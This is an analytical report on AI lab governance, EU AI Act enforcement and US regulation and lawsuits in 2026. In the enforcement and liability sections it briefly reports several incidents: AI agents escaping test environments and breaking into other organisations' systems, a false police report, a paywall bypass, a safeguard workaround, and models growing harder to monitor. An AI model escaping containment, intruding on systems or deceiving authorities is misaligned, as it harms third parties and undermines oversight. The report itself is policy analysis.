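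American investors aren't always in a hurry, either. Jeff Bezos, Mark Cuban and Eric Schmidt are among the individual backers of Advanced Machine Intelligence, a European research lab that Yann LeCun co-founded. According to HumanX (2026), the lab's chief executive has warned that commercial products may take years. These investors have accepted a delay that many European funds would refuse, though for the sake of research rather than safety.

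### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has tried to weaken its investors' control through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must consider more than profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its planned sale of shares, Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

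This duty makes it easier for directors to defend an unprofitable decision, such as holding back a dangerous model, but it doesn't specify when they should make one. The more important protection is the division of power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
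| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Amazon and Google therefore have money at stake but almost no votes. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law School about the influence of shareholders. Under the structure that Anthropic filed in October, public shareholders would lose any ordinary vote in which the founders united against them. However, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that if most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the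 public vote. That share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect a majority of the directors. The trust gained this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for it to choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three.

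Anthropic's trustees choose a majority of the board, but they don't decide whether the company releases a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy and daily management. The directors supervise the executives, who make most decisions about Claude. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, their main remedy would be to replace directors, and the model might be released before they could do so.

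The trustees' backgrounds matter for the same reason. Four of the five seats are filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and have little obvious reason to chase quarterly profits, but Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

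For now, much depends on the founders. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the filing's other figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which would greatly reduce their personal gain from growth without reducing their votes. Fortune has called the pledge "voluntary, revocable".

This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety, but not from rivals or the cost of those computing leases. No shareholder could stop the founders from delaying a model, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the data centres.

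Founder control is also common at companies that do much less safety work. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their control lets them do what they already wanted to do. Anthropic's structure can help preserve its safety work, but it doesn't explain why the founders wanted to do that work. Mistral is still private and hasn't had to publish a comparable prospectus, so outsiders can name its large investors but know much less about who could overrule Arthur Mensch.

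Both explanations involving money may be partly right. At any one time, the richest labs tend to do the most testing, with xAI as the obvious exception. Yet the leading labs weakened their promises to stop as they grew richer. Money can fund better tests while also making it more expensive to act on a bad result.

Mistral also has more money now. Its €3 billion round in September could easily pay for eleven biology and chemistry experts to examine a model, as Anthropic's experts did with Claude Opus 4.7. If Mistral releases future flagship models without publishing tests of this kind, lack of capital will be a much weaker explanation than it was in 2025.

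## What does the AI Act require of a model maker, and how is it enforced?

The AI Act takes away much of the freedom that developers of the most capable general-purpose models had to skip safety tests, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A developer's obligations depend mainly on the kind of model it has built.

### Is the model general-purpose?

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb for deciding which models count as general-purpose, because the range of tasks a model can do is hard to measure. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual calculations, known collectively as compute) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Mistral's language models and Black Forest Labs' image models meet both conditions. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count,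 however much compute its training took. A translation model is harder to classify, because it produces language but does mainly one job.

Most startups aren't subject to these rules because they aren't model providers. Under the guidelines, a hospital-software company that builds on a model from Mistral or OpenAI becomes a provider only if it changes the model heavily, which normally means using more than a third of the compute used in the original training. The company may still have duties for its own product under other parts of the Act.

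### The duties every provider has

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The documentation is for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice provides a standard form, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The form covers the model's size and design, its intended uses, the sources of its training data, how the developer reduced bias in that data, and how much computing power and energy the model used. Providers that sign the Code promise to keep these records for ten years and normally to answer downstream companies within 14 days.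 On copyright, they promise that their web crawlers will respect machine-readable opt-outs and won't get around paywalls.

These duties make a model easier for its customers to understand. But a provider could meet all of them and still sell a model that complies with dangerous requests, as long as the model isn't powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and architecture under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. The exemption makes some sense because people can study a published model directly. However, they can't tell from its parameters what text it learned from, so there is still a reason to require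 the summary.

A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. This matters more to Mistral than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models are closed and so wouldn't qualify anyway.

### When does a model pose systemic risk?

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that is large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, the Commission can consider the model's size, its test results and how many people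 and businesses use it.

A developer can count compute before anyone has tested the model, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets cheaper. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold, adding measures of capability and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

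Mistral's largest models show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which side of the line a model is on. Researchers usually estimate the compute used to train a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so its training would have reached 10^25 operations with about 14 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for a model it released the same week. The research group Epoch AI estimates Mistral Large 2's total at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

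Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is larger but may have needed less compute. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the formula. To reach the threshold, it would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for one of its models that year, so Mistral Large 3 could be above or below the threshold. Mistral Large 4 took far more compute, so it is more likely to be above it.

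All these figures are outside estimates, not disclosures by Mistral or classifications by the Commission. The formula also leaves out some compute that the Commission's guidelines count, such as the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Mistral's legal duties depend heavily on how Mistral Large 3 is classified. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it, its open licence exempts Mistral even from the documentation requirements, and these rules don't require Mistral to test it for dangerous abilities. The lack of published tests that lowered Mistral's score in the Future of Life Institute's index would then be poor practice but legal. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

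Arthur Mensch has claimed that Mistral's models can find the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. If that is true, the Commission would have a good reason to designate them as posing systemic risk, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

### What systemic risk adds

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

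The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter gives the detail. Under that chapter, a company first writes a safety framework. For each major risk, it normally defines tiers of increasing danger, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

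Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would first write realistic scenarios, such as a user with some laboratory training asking for help with the steps that usually go wrong. It would then test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with its risk tiers. If the risk was too high, the company would have to add safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, and assess the model again. It could release the model only after judging the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests had missed something. Before release, it would also send the AI Office a report on what it had done.

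After release, the company has to watch how people use and misuse the model, give enough independent evaluators free access to it, and review its framework at least once a year. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test the model in good faith. It has to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Under the chapter, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

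The main weakness of this system is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with the same test results could make different decisions about release while following their own frameworks. The Code limits this freedom by requiring companies to justify their criteria to the AI Office and keep their methods up to date with the best available. If Anthropic has biologists test its models, the AI Office can reasonably ask a competitor with a similar model why it doesn't. But under the Code, the effort should be proportionate to the risk, so a company with a much weaker model could justify doing less.

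Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that would help reduce risk. Mistral's lack of a public framework therefore doesn't prove that it has broken the Code, because the AI Office may have a framework that Mistral hasn't published.

Some of the chapter's requirements are easier to meet with an open-weight model. Releasing the weights is one way to give evaluators access, and a company no longer has to protect weights from theft once it has published them. But other safeguards, such as filters and restricted access, become much harder to enforce.

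### Who signed the Code?

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM from the United States. Cohere, Aleph Alpha's merger partner, has also signed. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign.

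xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It complained in 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign at all, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, aren't on the list either.

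A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the law. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signing mainly makes compliance more predictable, because the Commission will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code.

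Whether a company signed is a poor guide to how careful it is. Meta signed nothing, yet it scored four times as high in the institute's index as Mistral, which signed everything. Signing also requires almost nothing of some companies. Aleph Alpha, for example, can promise to follow the safety chapter without expecting it to apply to any of its models, because it makes small language models.

### What the AI Office can do

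Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone for neglecting them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's risk assessments and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls these talks its "first tool of choice".

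If talking doesn't work, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also have the provider restrict EU sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine. McNeil (2026) adds in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation.

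The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the fixed amount is higher, so one with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

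A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how inspections and proceedings work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the text. The Commission can ask for anything from ordinary access over the internet to the source code and the model's weights, including every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which questions the inspectors are asking. Otherwise, a provider could learn what the tests were and train its model to pass them.

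The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors in the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the labs.

In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if the model threatens serious harm and the provider appears to have broken the law. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends.

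Taking an open-weight model off the market achieves much less, since people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The Commission's best chance to prevent harm from such a model is before release, and the Commission depends heavily on the provider to tell it that a powerful model is coming.

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products that a provider builds on its own model (such as ChatGPT), and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products, so they would normally be responsible for a recruitment tool that a small company built on a Mistral model.

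### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU changed parts of this schedule in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

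| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers over those models; most rules on labelling AI content and chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for machine-readable marks |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
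| 2 December 2027 | Rules for many high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The delay mostly affects companies that sell finished products, such as software for screening job applicants. Frontier labs got no extension for new models. An older model such as Mistral Large 2 has until August 2027 to comply under a transition period already in the Act.

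Besides postponing some requirements, the Omnibus added the ban on sexual content, made it easier for companies to use personal data to look for bias in their systems, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The labelling rules went ahead. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and companies must label deepfakes. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, though systems already on sale had until 2 December to add them. Mistral had a reason to use that time, since the Future of Life Institute had found no such marks in its output.

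### Enough staff?

Estimates of how many people do this work differ slightly. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who gave figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people. The counts probably come from different dates or include different staff in the unit.

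The Commission has also asked for 38 more employees. McNeil said they were already joining, but Soares reported that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

All of these figures are far below the 100 people that the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted in the safety unit. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A staff of 36 specialists might manage if they concentrated on the 5 to 15 companies the drafters had in mind, with two to seven specialists per company, but would find it much harder to examine hundreds of models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on those few companies.

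Outside help eases the shortage. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened confidential channels for companies that build on other firms' models and for whistleblowers, who could save inspectors months of work by reporting, for example, that a lab skipped a test.

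### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Wright (2026) gives the same date in *AI Round-Up August 2026*.

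*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

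The Commission didn't publish a list of the companies that received requests. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mistral could be in either group. If it received no request, that wouldn't be evidence that the Commission was satisfied with it or favoured it as a European company.

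### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

In the hardest early case, agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer and got into other organisations' systems. Foo (2026) reported that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies test models in environments the models can't break out of.

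On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. According to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, members also discussed recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is sensible because the Code relies on companies monitoring their models after release.

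The next step could be a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc dates the requests about the breaches to October. These may have been a second round, or the August requests, which the press connected with the two companies only in October.

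The incidents are legally difficult because they happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape from a laboratory doesn't clearly belong to either category. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such models, and lawyers quoted in the press doubted that it does.

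The Commission has at least two possible replies. Stanciuc recounts that people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports this reading, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law beyond what the Act covers.

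The Commission could also ask which models were involved. A maker will find it harder to rely on an exclusion for work done before release if its model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

If the exclusion covers these incidents, the AI Office could punish a lab for releasing a badly tested model but not for letting an unreleased one attack a hospital. That would leave a large gap, because companies usually discover what their most capable models can do before they sell them.

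### The pressure to go further

Campaigners worry that the Commission will go no further than requesting information. In November three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

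The letter's best argument is that the EU should be able to check providers' claims itself, including how much compute a company used and whether its test results are accurate. Whether the strictest duties apply depends largely on what providers declare about their own models. The Commission can designate a model that its maker hasn't reported, but it needs reliable information to do so, and most of the evidence about safety also comes from the provider. For Mistral Large 3, a small error in the compute that Mistral reports could decide whether the Act presumes a systemic risk.

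The Commission also faces pressure not to penalize American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would face serious consequences. Soares reports that campaigners had already urged the Commission that month to use its new AI powers with confidence. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

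As of 6 December, four months into enforcement, the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the Act. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, it had sent only requests for information. Before it can fine either company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, so a fine before 2027 is very unlikely.

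## Do differences in law explain how the firms behave?

By December 2026 the United States regulated AI too, so the common explanation for European caution, that only the EU regulates AI, was out of date. The US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks, and California had sued OpenAI, while the EU's AI Office was still sending out questions. American AI law is scattered across states, agencies and courts, but a developer that ignores it can lose a great deal of money.

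### Three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

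New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

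California asks for more than the EU does in two ways. SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework, with some redactions, whereas the EU's Code of Practice calls for a summary at most. SB 53 also requires large developers to give the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models that only their own staff use. The AI Act may not cover those models.

No Californian official has powers like the AI Office's to demand a model's weights and test the model. California mostly holds a company to its own promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law gives companies a reason to promise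 less, because a developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

### The June order and the federal agencies

The harshest American action so far came from the federal government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

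The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround, and that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

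The order shows that an American developer can lose its best product overnight because of a weakness in its safeguards. It is much less clear that this teaches companies to be careful. Anthropic says it had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours over the weeks before launch. The US government suspended Fable anyway, apparently because the model was so capable, while less careful companies with weaker models kept selling theirs. Nobody published a standard, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how strong their own safeguards had to be.

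European politicians mostly concluded from the American security order that Europe was too dependent on American AI, which strengthened the European argument for developing AI faster. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes French, Finnish and British politicians who wanted more AI capacity at home. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised the UK for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

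*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The FTC doesn't need an AI statute for this, because ordinary deception law applies if a company tells customers that its models are safe when it knows they aren't. That law is harder to use against a company that has promised little.

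### Can Washington override the states?

At the beginning of December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to displace them. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

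Congress has been reluctant to ban state AI regulation. It rejected the first proposal to do so, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

The leading bills now combine federal safety duties with limits on state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Existing state laws on frontier AI would have survived, but one campaigner said in the Washington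 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and would replace improvised measures like the June order. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify an emergency restriction, and violating the restriction could cost up to $10 million a day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. That version now has a better chance in the House because her party takes control there in January.

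Pressure from Washington and the industry may have already weakened one state law. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder version based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. xAI has also sued over California's training-data law (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). It objected to disclosure in Europe too, refusing to sign the EU Code's transparency and copyright chapters.

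### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

The AI Act mostly sets rules for companies to follow before anything goes wrong, while American law relies more on making them pay afterwards. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard work in the economics of law, explains when each approach works better. Liability has the advantage when companies know their risks better than a regulator does, and it costs the courts nothing until someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

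AI developers do know their models better than any official. But the ability to pay is a serious problem for frontier safety. Suppose a company worth €20 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a €100 billion disaster, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an average of €500 million of harm a year:

0.5% × €100 billion = €500 million

The company can't lose more than it is worth, however, so the safeguard saves it only €100 million in expected damages:

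0.5% × €20 billion = €100 million

If the safeguard costs €200 million, society should want it, but the company won't buy it even if courts work perfectly. Liability works much better for smaller harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as one person's injury, because preventing them is worth as much to the company as to society.

Most of the American lawsuits concern harms of that smaller kind. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Two of their claims rest on strict liability, so they would have to prove that the product was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's attorney general made similar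 claims in a ten-count suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change products. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines sued it in August 2025. It may already have been planning them, but it had a strong reason to hurry. Mistral has not faced a comparable number of lawsuits, but it also has far fewer teenage users.

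California is now trying to use liability law before a disaster happens. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for activity that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct. The suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from state investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

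The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to how OpenAI was "developing and testing" its models, as well as to what it sold. Lawyers doubt whether the EU AI Act covers development and testing. If California wins, centuries-old American nuisance law will have covered more of an AI lab's work than the EU law written specifically for AI.

Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which agents sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. The groups want to freeze the companies' models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of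 'catastrophic' risks* (2026).

American law can also penalize caution. In September, soon after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down together, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A lab that slowed down alone wouldn't risk being accused of such an agreement.

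The EU is strengthening its own liability law with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that American plaintiffs have had to argue in court. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but needn't prove carelessness. Harm includes medically recognised psychological damage. Courts presume that a product was defective if the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The second presumption could give the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems extra force once they apply.

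Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company would need another legal basis to claim for damage an AI agent did to its network. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a startup builds such software into a product it sells, the startup is liable for the software's defects, so a small European company could have to pay for a flaw in a model that somebody else trained.

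A second EU proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of the gaps by making it easier to prove that a company's negligence had caused an AI system to do harm, including by discriminating. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by biased software must still rely mainly on national law and the EU's older rules on discrimination and data protection.

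### Does the home market make a difference?

The AI Act binds both Mistral and OpenAI, so it can't by itself make them behave differently. But Mistral may have more to lose, because an American company can leave the EU or withhold products from it. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models over what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Mistral couldn't do either without abandoning the governments and banks that are central to its business.

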